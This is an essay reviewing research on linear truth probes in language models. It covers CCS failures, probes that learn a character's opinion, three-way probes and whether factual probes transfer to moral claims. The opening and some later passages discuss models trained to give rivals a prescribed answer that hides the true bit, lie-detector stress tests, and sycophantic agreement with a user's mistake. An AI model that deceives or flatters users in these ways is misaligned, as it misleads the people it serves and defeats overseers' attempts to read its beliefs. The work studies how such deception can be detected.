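Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to play this game, fitted a probe on ally conversations and tested it on rival ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which means it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards, and therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true bit, so the hidden states still contained it.

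The comparison is limited because the better probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt explicitly included the bit, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. The reversal also did not occur in every model. In two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained only on ally conversations still ranked the true bits mostly correctly (AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969). Probes trained on equally ambiguous labels can therefore measure different things in different models.

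Researchers can address this problem by training probes on claims for which the explanations predict different results. For factual claims, these could include common misconceptions, which are false but widely believed, and obscure facts, which are true but rarely mentioned. For "eating meat is wrong", researchers can't separate truth from the alternatives this way without first deciding whether the claim is true. They can still separate the alternatives from one another, because surveys measure popular belief and repeated questions reveal the model's usual answer. They can also vary endorsement by changing the speaker, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) does with historical figures.

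### Probes that predict a character's opinion

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) needs no labels, so labelling mistakes can't mislead it. Burns and colleagues expected it to find truth because few other features in a model were likely to be consistent across negations. The proof by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that other features can satisfy CCS equally well takes only a few lines. Take any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Let the probe give h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text. Both parts of the loss are then zero:

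L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

For example, let h be 1 when "Yes" is the liberal answer to a political question and 0 when it is the conservative one. For "Should abortion be legal?", the probe gives "Yes" a 1 and "No" a 0, and for "Should the death penalty be legal?", it gives the reverse. The probe has the lowest possible loss, but it has found the liberal answer to each question.

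A second theorem covers imperfect probes. A probe can be made to give another feature's answers by replacing each of its two outputs, p, with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from that feature's. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, this change leaves the probe's loss the same. Both theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can represent every feature or that training would find a misleading one.

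Adding more rules of probability would not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability just as well as "true" does. When they tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, the probes had losses of at most 0.013 but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation.

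Farquhar and colleagues also tested what CCS finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

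In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees. It then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented her opinion itself. In each text, "positive" or "negative" appeared once as Alice's view and once as the answer, so a probe could have succeeded by checking whether the two words matched.

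Another experiment did not state Alice's opinion on the test questions. The prompt instead contained examples in which she identified the topics of short texts correctly, except for those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. On new texts about companies, almost half gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the correct answer. A researcher who had trained only one CCS probe could therefore have found either the correct topic or Alice's answer.

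Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the results count mainly against unsupervised methods. But researchers lack labels for disputed moral claims. Levinstein and Herrmann explain that CCS also can't represent uncertainty. Scores of 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation are perfectly consistent, but they have a confidence loss of 0.16, compared with 0.0001 for scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme scores, even for a claim about the minimum wage where the model represents the evidence as mixed.

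### What tests on unlikely text can rule out

The best answer to these doubts comes from statements that are true but unlikely as text. Marks and Tegmark, for example, used negated statements to compare truth probes with probes trained on likely and unlikely text. Truth and text probability conflict most in their negated Spanish translations, where the correlation is −0.89. A probe that tracked only text probability would tend to rank the false statements there above the true ones.

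*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the wording alone could explain the transfer. Its baseline classifier uses only the words and short word sequences in each statement, not hidden states. Trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, it scored 0.49, about chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 on the same test in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

These tests make it unlikely that the probes depend only on word frequency or sentence probability, but the probes may still be tracking popular belief. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" produces a statement that is false and that hardly anyone believes. Adding more negated statements will not separate truth from popular belief as long as the underlying facts are uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

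There is also evidence that a truth direction can follow what a model has learned to accept. *Social Priors* compares versions of a model fine-tuned on four rival "worlds", each with its own set of claims. It scores the claims using a truth direction fitted on the original model with only cities and Spanish words. In all 12 cases that the researchers could test, negating the claims of a model's own world lowered their scores, while negating those of the three rival worlds raised them. Because the same direction favoured different worlds in different models, it can't have been tracking truth alone. The result fits the belief explanation better. It also suggests that a truth probe might give a high score to one side's account of a contested issue if the model had absorbed that account during training.

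Levinstein and Herrmann set a stricter standard, counting a probe's output as the model's belief only if the model uses that information. In their example, someone whose uncle always gets share prices wrong can make accurate forecasts by reversing his predictions, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he does not act on them. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information that the model never uses. Steering can test whether the model uses it, and Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments did change how models labelled simple facts. A probe for moral claims would need its own steering test, since a direction that affects answers about Spanish words may have no effect on answers about eating meat.

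### How text could give rise to a truth direction

If models learn a truth direction from patterns in text, we may be able to tell what the direction represents by looking at those patterns. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to tell truthful groups of authors from untruthful ones by the features each group's texts share. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a truth direction can develop even without differences in style, as long as true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

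Their artificial texts each contain two subjects with an attribute for each, for instance "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from a set of |A| possible attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first attribute was correct can give the correct second attribute a probability of only

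ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

A model that does keep track can be certain of the second attribute whenever the first was correct. When |A| is large, this reduces the average prediction error by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is 1 bit if half of the texts are true and about 0.14 bits if 98% are.

The model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the first subject and, in effect, subtracts the attribute given in the text. If the two match, much of the signal cancels out, leaving a shorter vector than a mismatch does. The model then rescales its hidden states to a standard length, a common step called normalisation, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. Before normalisation, linear probes could not separate true from false texts.

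Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event had happened. Only 2.1% of the mentions were definitely false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. They also found that Llama 3 8B gave correct answers a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after true ones. Moving its hidden states towards the true side tended to raise that probability again. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could develop, and do not expect real models to work exactly this way.

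In this account, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in training. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". This gives the right answer for the location of Lyon but would give the wrong one for a misconception that most texts repeat.

Ravfogel and colleagues do not discuss political text, so applying their mechanism to it requires inference. Suppose every article comes from one of two equally large camps, each with a fixed position on every issue. If an article begins by supporting gun control, the model can identify its camp and predict its position on abortion. Without that information, each position has a probability of one half, so knowing the camp saves one bit. That is about seven times the 0.14 bits the model would save by tracking truth in text that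 is 98% true. Real articles are much less uniform, but representing an article's political camp could still improve a model's predictions at least as much as representing its truth.

This would probably not produce the same direction as factual truth. In the artificial texts, the model compares each attribute with a single memorised answer, whereas a disputed political question has a different answer for each camp. A model would have to learn each camp's answer and compare a new claim with the answer that fits the text so far. It could then develop two signals, one for the author's camp and one for whether the author would agree with the claim.

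A probe trained on cities is unlikely to pick up the camp signal, since both camps agree about Lyon, but CCS or a probe trained on political claims easily could. The other signal, whether the author would agree with the claim, is a bigger problem for factual probes, because ordinary authors agree with "Lyon is in France" and disagree with "Lyon is in Peru". A city probe could rely on this signal throughout its training and then give the voter fraud claim a high score in the middle of an article by someone who believes it.

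Training would not necessarily make the model favor the more accurate camp either. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on text that contained both correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model showed a 59.0% preference for the correct answers. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth in the main experiments. Models did favor the truth over a different kind of false rule, and the paper does not establish which properties of a rule make the difference. If political worldviews resemble the first kind of false rule, a model could learn a consistent but mistaken worldview as easily as an accurate one.

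### If moral claims have no truth value

Researchers can compare a probe's score for the voter fraud claim with the facts. They could do the same for "eating meat is wrong" only if moral claims can be true or false, which philosophers debate.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a probe could in principle track moral truth. The remaining difficulty would be finding labels that all sides accept.

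Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts, but that there are no moral facts. In their view, nothing is wrong, so "lying to a jury is wrong" and "telling a jury the truth is wrong" are both false. A probe that measured truth would have to give both a low score. A probe that gave only the claim about lying a high score would look successful to most people, but an error theorist would conclude that it was tracking something other than truth, such as popular belief.

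Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe facts. If so, "eating meat is wrong" resembles "I like that plan", which Marks and Tegmark give as an example of an opinion that their definition of truth does not cover. In the simplest version of expressivism, moral claims are neither true nor false, so truth cannot explain a probe's score on them, and only the other five explanations remain. Other expressivists accept that a moral claim can be called true, but hold that calling it true only means agreeing with it. A score for moral truth would then be hard to distinguish from a score for what the current speaker endorses.

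Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of a person or culture. If a probe's score for "eating meat is wrong" rose when the model played a vegan activist, a relativist could accept that the probe was still tracking truth by the activist's standards. But if the score for the voter fraud claim rose when the model played someone who believed it, the probe would be wrong under any view of ethics.

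Researchers can look for a model's default belief under any of these views, but disputed moral questions require a different procedure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discards questions that the assistant usually gets factually wrong, to restrict the study to the model's demonstrated knowledge. Disputed moral questions have no agreed answer to check against, so consistency is the only available test. If a model gives different answers when asked five times whether eating meat is wrong, it has no default belief about this, and a high or low truth score must have some other explanation.

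## How probes treat claims that are neither known true nor known false

A truth probe is trained on only two labels, so it classifies almost every claim as true or false. Even a score near the boundary doesn't show that the model is unsure.

Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers, one for how much support for a claim the model met in training and one for how much it met against the claim. A truth probe could then use the weights (1, −1), which subtract the second number from the first:

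| Claim | Support for | Support against | Weighted sum | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Lyon is in Peru | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| A $15 minimum wage reduces employment | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Staakess is in Marbate (both invented) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The probe gives the same score to a claim with plenty of evidence on both sides and to a claim about a place that doesn't exist. The sum of the two numbers would separate these claims, at 8 against 0, but nothing in the training data would lead the probe to learn it. A middling score can also mean that the probe classifies sentences of this kind poorly, even though the model has a clear assessment of them. An unknown claim may also score high or low, because any unrelated feature that lies partly along the truth direction can shift its score.

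Some sentences lack a truth value even when we know all the relevant facts. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) describe five patients who took a drug, three of whom improved. Adults often judge both "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" to be neither completely true nor completely false. The researchers gave seven chat models 100 scenarios of this kind and allowed "neither" as an answer. No model answered "neither" to both sentences in more than 15% of scenarios, and the models called the negated sentence false 84% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average share of scenarios with two "neither" answers from 5% to 1%.

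These are written answers, so the hidden states may still distinguish false claims from claims that are neither true nor false, even though the answers don't. If the hidden states don't distinguish them either, a truth probe could give low scores to both. On the simplest version of expressivism, all moral claims are neither true nor false.

### A probe with three answers

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes a probe that can also answer "neither". It defines the three answers by how strongly the model's internal knowledge K supports a claim φ or its negation ¬φ:

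- φ is true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds, ζ and ξ.

With both thresholds at 0.8, a claim with a probability of 0.95 counts as true, and one with a probability of 0.6 counts as neither true nor false. The minimum-wage claim would be neither if the model represented the evidence as evenly split. A claim about an invented city would also be neither, so the definition does not distinguish disputed claims from unknown ones.

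Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as statements that two-way probes cannot handle, but they did not test any. Their three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements in all three contain invented names, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." The city dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 with invented names.

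Their probe, sAwMIL, considers every token in a statement instead of only the last. It consists of three linear classifiers, each of which separates one label from the other two. To train a classifier, they first find the tokens that best distinguish its label. They keep only those in the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and then train the final classifier on the selected tokens. The three scores are rescaled and combined into probabilities:

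p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

For example, rescaled scores of 0 for true, 0 for false and 3 for neither give probabilities of about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91.

Conformal prediction then uses separate labelled statements to turn scores into a set of possible labels. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and a set with several labels indicates uncertainty. This probability is guaranteed only if new statements resemble the labelled ones, so the guarantee would not carry over from city locations to political claims.

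In tests on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often confidently classified statements with invented names as true or false, even with conformal prediction added and uncertain results counted as "neither". sAwMIL did much better and also transferred better between datasets. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because sAwMIL's training data included "neither" statements and the two-way probes' training data did not.

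Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They take this as evidence that models do not represent truth and falsehood along a single axis. Part of the result may come from the method, because each classifier has to separate its own class of statements from both the opposite class and invented names. If the hidden states of invented names lie off the line between true and false, the two directions will not be exactly opposite.

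The "neither" classifier could succeed by recognising unfamiliar names, without representing whether a claim has a truth value. "Eating meat is wrong" contains only common words, so a classifier that relies on unfamiliar names would have no basis for labelling it "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements may not capture how models represent unknown or ambiguous facts.

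### Invented places and well-known fiction

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether familiarity matters. They added statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean," to the same three datasets. They then used sAwMIL on 16 models to separate true statements from all others.

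Next, they relabelled the statements containing invented names as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its classifications changed. They did the same with the fictional statements, and with random numbers statistically similar to real hidden states. The models stayed the same, so the changes reflect only how far the probe's boundary moved to fit the new labels.

| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
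|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Well-known fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

In the word dataset, most of the changes after relabelling invented names were true statements that the probe no longer classified as true. When Dies and colleagues relabelled only the statements that are true within their story, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas", few classifications changed. (Ying and colleagues treat truth within fiction as a separate kind of truth.)

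The positions of the hidden states partly explain the contrast. In the city dataset, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for statements with invented names, and 2.28 for fictional statements. A probe can therefore classify fiction as "true" without much change to its boundary between ordinary true and false statements, but classifying statements with invented names as "true" changes that boundary more.

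Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since the models have probably read about Bikini Bottom but not about an invented city. The number of statements could also contribute, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The city dataset has 1,752 statements with invented names and 700 fictional ones. In the medicine dataset the counts are closer, at 1,000 and 804, yet relabelling the statements with invented names still changed about nine times as many classifications as relabelling the fictional ones. Spelling could also play a part, since the letter patterns in fictional names differ from those in real ones. However, that difference was smallest for cities, where fictional and true statements were furthest apart in the hidden states.

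If familiarity is what matters, the voter fraud claim should behave more like fiction than like a claim about an invented city, because it appears often in training data. But fiction usually appears in stories, whereas the voter fraud claim usually appears in news articles alongside ordinary facts, so its hidden states could lie among those of factual statements. Dies and colleagues leave disputed and opinion-based claims to future work.

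### Does the truth signal spread out when a model knows less?

A model's knowledge may also affect how easily a single direction captures truth. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted one hidden state from the other, then found the direction that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. The study compared this direction with a logistic regression probe trained on labels. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

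| Test pairs | Main direction of difference | Trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs of harder facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs mixing the harder facts with a second dataset | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the harder facts. Vicidomini concludes that the truth signal lies mostly on one axis when a model knows the facts and spreads over more dimensions when it knows less.

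The evidence for this is weak. The gap grew by only 0.011 from the common facts to the harder ones, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.022 that Vicidomini estimates for one AUROC on 250 pairs. Vicidomini also reports that the gap shrinks as knowledge increases within each family of models. That holds for the two Llama models, but in the Granite family the model with more knowledge had a slightly larger gap (0.150 against 0.144). The chat version of Gemma 2 had slightly less knowledge than the base version, yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098).

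The gap is also a poor measure of the number of dimensions, because a logistic regression probe also uses a single direction. A large gap may only mean that the trained direction subtracts out features that the main direction of difference includes, as in the earlier example with famous and obscure cities.

The lower scores on harder facts may simply reflect that a probe has less to detect when the model doesn't know the answer. The larger gap for mixed data matters more for contested claims. A political test set might combine economics, election results and ethics, and a single direction could do badly on the mixture even if the model had a clear assessment of each claim.

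### Forecasts

Forecasts have an advantage over invented names because they are uncertain when the model makes them, but researchers can check them later. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for forecasting. They gave it questions about future events along with news articles, and trained probes to predict whether its answers would prove correct.

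Probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The researchers' preferred probe, which combines hidden states from many tokens later in the response, ranked forecasts about as well as the model's stated confidence did (0.756 against 0.758). But the probe was better calibrated. Its scores differed from the share of forecasts that came true by an average of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.75, for instance, it was right only 44% of the time.

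Sarfati and colleagues also found better calibration in two other models. In one of them, the probe reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.054. On questions from Al Jazeera, which differed from the training data, the first model's probe had an error of 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

A middling score from such a probe is easier to interpret than one from a truth probe. If it gives a forecast 0.3, about 30% of similar forecasts should turn out to be correct. But the probe could do fairly well just by detecting whether the prompt contained a likely answer, rather than a judgement about the future. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

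The experiment also doesn't test whether a truth probe trained on statements about cities carries over to forecasts. The probes were trained on forecasts with known outcomes to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. The same approach could work for "People will land on Mars by 2040", given enough earlier forecasts of a similar kind, but not for "eating meat is wrong", because no later event will provide a label.

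### Open scientific questions and disputed claims

Very little published work examines whether hidden states represent that a claim is disputed. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) notes more generally that research on getting models to explicitly represent human disagreement "remains limited". The closest evidence comes from what models write and the probabilities they assign to possible answers.

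In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 694 questions with disputed answers from Wikipedia. They looked for edits to controversial articles in which one editor changed a word and another changed it back, then filtered out vandalism and synonyms. For each question, they sampled ten answers from each of three models, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers were spread across these groups.

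Without any supporting text in the prompt, disputed questions had higher average entropy than questions with stable answers in Llama 2 (19.0 against 17.7) and Mistral (12.4 against 11.5). The averages were almost the same in Qwen2 (10.40 against 10.43). Even a consistent difference would have been hard to interpret because, as Marjanović and colleagues point out, a model can be uncertain when it has conflicting information or when it has too little.

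*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree more about how to label a text when human annotators also disagree. The models' outputs therefore reflect something that divides people, but this may be ambiguity in the text or the instructions, so the finding does not show that the models represent the dispute.

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 scientific claims about health. They then presented counter-claims with varying evidence, from sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The models changed their ratings little for clearly false claims, but more for overstated ones and for reasonable ones worded in absolute terms. In the two models whose output probabilities were available, uncertainty about a rating correlated only weakly with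 how far the rating moved (0.18 or 0.19 for each model's best uncertainty measure).

Qi and Lerman's results suggest that models treat clearly false claims differently from partly accurate ones, but they don't cover open scientific questions. An overstated health claim goes beyond the evidence, whereas the evidence on an open question doesn't settle the answer. Qi and Lerman also measured the probabilities that models assigned to each possible rating, not hidden states, so their results don't show whether a truth probe would score the two kinds of claim differently.

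### How to separate "disputed" from "unknown"

An experiment could separate these properties by using claims that combine them in all four ways:

| | Undisputed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled by evidence** | Lyon is in France | Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election |
| **Not settled by evidence** | The Milky Way has an even number of stars | A $15 minimum wage reduces employment |

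Researchers would train a probe to separate disputed claims from undisputed ones in the top row, then test it on the bottom row. They would train only on claims that the model answers correctly and consistently, so that the probe couldn't rely on the model's uncertainty. If the probe rated the minimum-wage claim as more disputed than the claim about stars, and did so across many similar pairs, that would be evidence that the model represents dispute separately from uncertainty.

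The researchers would train a second probe to separate settled from unsettled claims using only the left column, then test it on the right column. If the probe also gave high "unsettled" scores to the voter fraud claim, the model might represent disputed and unknown claims similarly.

The probes could still learn to detect political topics, because disputed claims are more often about politics. Each of the four groups would need both political and non-political claims. For example, "The US Senate has 100 members" is political, settled and undisputed. "Exactly nine US senators in 1850 were left-handed" is also political and undisputed, but unsettled. "Vaccines cause autism" is disputed but concerns medicine. Surveys or reverted Wikipedia edits could be used to label claims as disputed or undisputed.

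Negation can also be used to check a dispute probe, because adding "not" to a claim reverses its truth value but does not change whether people dispute it. The probe should therefore give similar scores to "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism". If the scores reversed, the probe would probably be tracking truth or the presence of "not".

Researchers could also keep the claim the same and vary whether the prompt describes it as disputed. One prompt could say that historians have argued for decades about the city's location, and another that no record of its location survives. Both would then state "Staakess is in Marbate". A probe that separated the two could be picking up words like "argued", so the prompts used to test it would have to describe the dispute in different words from those used to train it. Repeating the claim would control for familiarity with the names,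 but the experiment would test only disputes described in the prompt, not those the language model learned about in its own training.

Steering could then show whether the model uses the direction. Adding the direction to the hidden states for the claim about stars should make the model more likely to write that experts disagree, rather than that nobody knows. If this only made the answer more hesitant, the direction would be better described as representing general uncertainty.

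Surveys already show that people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, so the experiment would not require anyone to decide whether the claim is true. A dispute probe that worked on factual claims should give "eating meat is wrong" a high score and "lying to a jury is wrong" a low one.

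## Whether truth probes carry over to moral statements

In the models that Ying and colleagues tested, probes trained only on factual statements, such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes," also did well on simple everyday moral cases, such as someone telling a jury the correct information. We would expect this if models represented moral and factual truth in the same way, but the probes may have been responding to approval, or to the difference between good and bad, rather than to truth. The moral cases were also ones that hardly anyone would disagree about.

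### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues built a dataset called FLEED, named after the kinds of truth it covers: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the statements except the ethical ones, with about 600 true and 600 false statements of each kind.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
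| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |

They describe ethical truth as "behaviors generally recognized as ethical". For this category, they took 4,000 descriptions of actions, each under 100 characters long, from ETHICS, an existing dataset of moral judgements.

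The ethical examples also differ in format. The user describes an action, and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". For the other four kinds, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the statement. In both formats, the probe uses only the hidden states of the assistant's reply, averaged over its tokens.

The main experiments used logistic regression probes at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind of statement it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds also transferred well to the other four, with a probe trained on definitions reaching 0.99 on empirical facts. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. The probes did badly on two kinds of lying, including agreeing with a user's mistake.

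Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe based on how well they transferred, so a probe at an arbitrary layer would probably do worse. The moral examples are also easy. Judging that it is wrong to lie to a jury takes about as many steps as recalling the capital of France, and far fewer than counting how many of five cities are in Germany. The result therefore suggests that moral content alone does not stop a factual probe from working, but it doesn't show how well the probe would work on moral questions that take several steps to answer.

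### What the moral examples test

"I told the jury the correct information" is not a moral claim, because it only reports what someone did. The moral claim is the assistant's reply. A description and a reply can combine in four ways:

| Action | Reply | Is the reply correct? | Is the action acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I told the jury the correct information | This is not wrong | Yes | Yes |
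| I told the jury the correct information | This is wrong | No | Yes |
| I told the jury false information | This is wrong | Yes | No |
| I told the jury false information | This is not wrong | No | No |

Ying and colleagues do not state how they labelled these combinations, and the labels affect what the transfer result means. Suppose they labelled an example "true" when the reply was correct, and all four combinations were equally common. A probe that detected only whether the action was acceptable would have an AUROC of 0.5, as would one that detected only the word "not". Strong transfer would then be good evidence that the probe detects whether a moral judgement is correct, or at least whether the model accepts it.

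If "true" instead meant that the action was acceptable, the probe could succeed by telling good actions from bad ones, without assessing the reply. Labelling the reply would match the rest of the dataset, where the label applies to what the assistant writes. But ethical truth is described as a set of "behaviors", which suggests that the label may apply to the action.

Even if the labels apply to the reply, the correct reply is usually also the more predictable one. After a description of lying to a jury, "This is wrong" is much more likely to appear than "This is not wrong". Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate truth from predictability in factual claims. A moral version could place several incorrect replies before each new action to make the incorrect reply the more likely one.

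A baseline that uses only the wording would also help. *How High Is 0.6?* trained one on "larger than" statements, and it scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements. Wording can therefore greatly affect transfer, though here it would probably lower the probe's score. Many false statements in FLEED come from adding "not" to a true one, and a probe that had learned to associate "not" with falsehood would tend to label "This is not wrong" false even when it was correct.

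### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

To explain why some probes transfer and others don't, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. Ordinary cosine similarity was close to zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. They therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes into account how much the hidden states actually vary along each direction. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

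cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. If Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that every number in the hidden state varies equally and independently, the formula reduces to ordinary cosine similarity.

Suppose each hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has weights (1, 2) and the other has (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which makes them look opposed, but their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or about 0.92. Although the probes give the second number weights of opposite sign, it varies so little that they still rank most statements in the same order.

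Each hidden state in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so differences between two probes in the other dimensions barely affect the probes' scores. Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five types of artificial data, Mahalanobis similarity explained at least 95% of the variation, while ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 1%.

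The close fit is less surprising given how Mahalanobis similarity is calculated. It is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If a probe trained on ethics separates the ethical examples almost perfectly, any factual probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must separate them well too.

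The measure therefore can't identify what the probes have in common, because two probes would have a high similarity whether they both detected truth or both detected approval. It also can't predict transfer to "eating meat is wrong" without a probe already trained on disputed moral claims, and training that probe would require labels for those claims.

Ying and colleagues also use this result to answer Azizian and colleagues, who had relied on ordinary cosine similarity. Their criticism of that measure is convincing, but it does not change the finding that probes for biology and mathematics mostly failed on other tasks.

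### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that models contain some truth directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for a few kinds and some that work for only one. A single probe can mix all of these, so they developed a removal procedure, based on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to separate the directions.

The procedure starts by training a probe on all the kinds of truth together, including the examples of lying. Let v be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. They remove it from every hidden state h:

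h ← h − (h · v)v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from the hidden state h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The old probe can no longer separate the examples, so the researchers train a new one on what remains and remove its direction too. Each repetition gives another direction at right angles to the earlier ones. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading, and the next four also did well on every kind of example.

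They then repeat the procedure with smaller groups, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove directions that only these kinds share. The main text and the appendix give different numbers of directions for these intermediate steps. Finally, they train probes on one kind at a time, using the remaining information. Most of the resulting directions are accurate on their own kind and close to chance on all the others.

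The general directions could classify both factual and moral statements correctly even if the model had no shared notion of truth. Suppose that a model stored factual truth in one number and moral truth in another, so that true and false factual statements had hidden states of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false moral statements had (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on both kinds would learn the weights (1, 1) and classify every statement correctly. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. A probe trained only on the factual statements would learn (1, 0) and give every moral statement a score of zero. Transfer from facts to ethics is therefore better evidence of overlap than the success of a jointly trained probe.

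A second experiment used LEACE, a method that alters hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes for the others. Those probes still classified their own kind of truth almost perfectly, so none of them depended on the erased information, but some no longer worked on certain other kinds.

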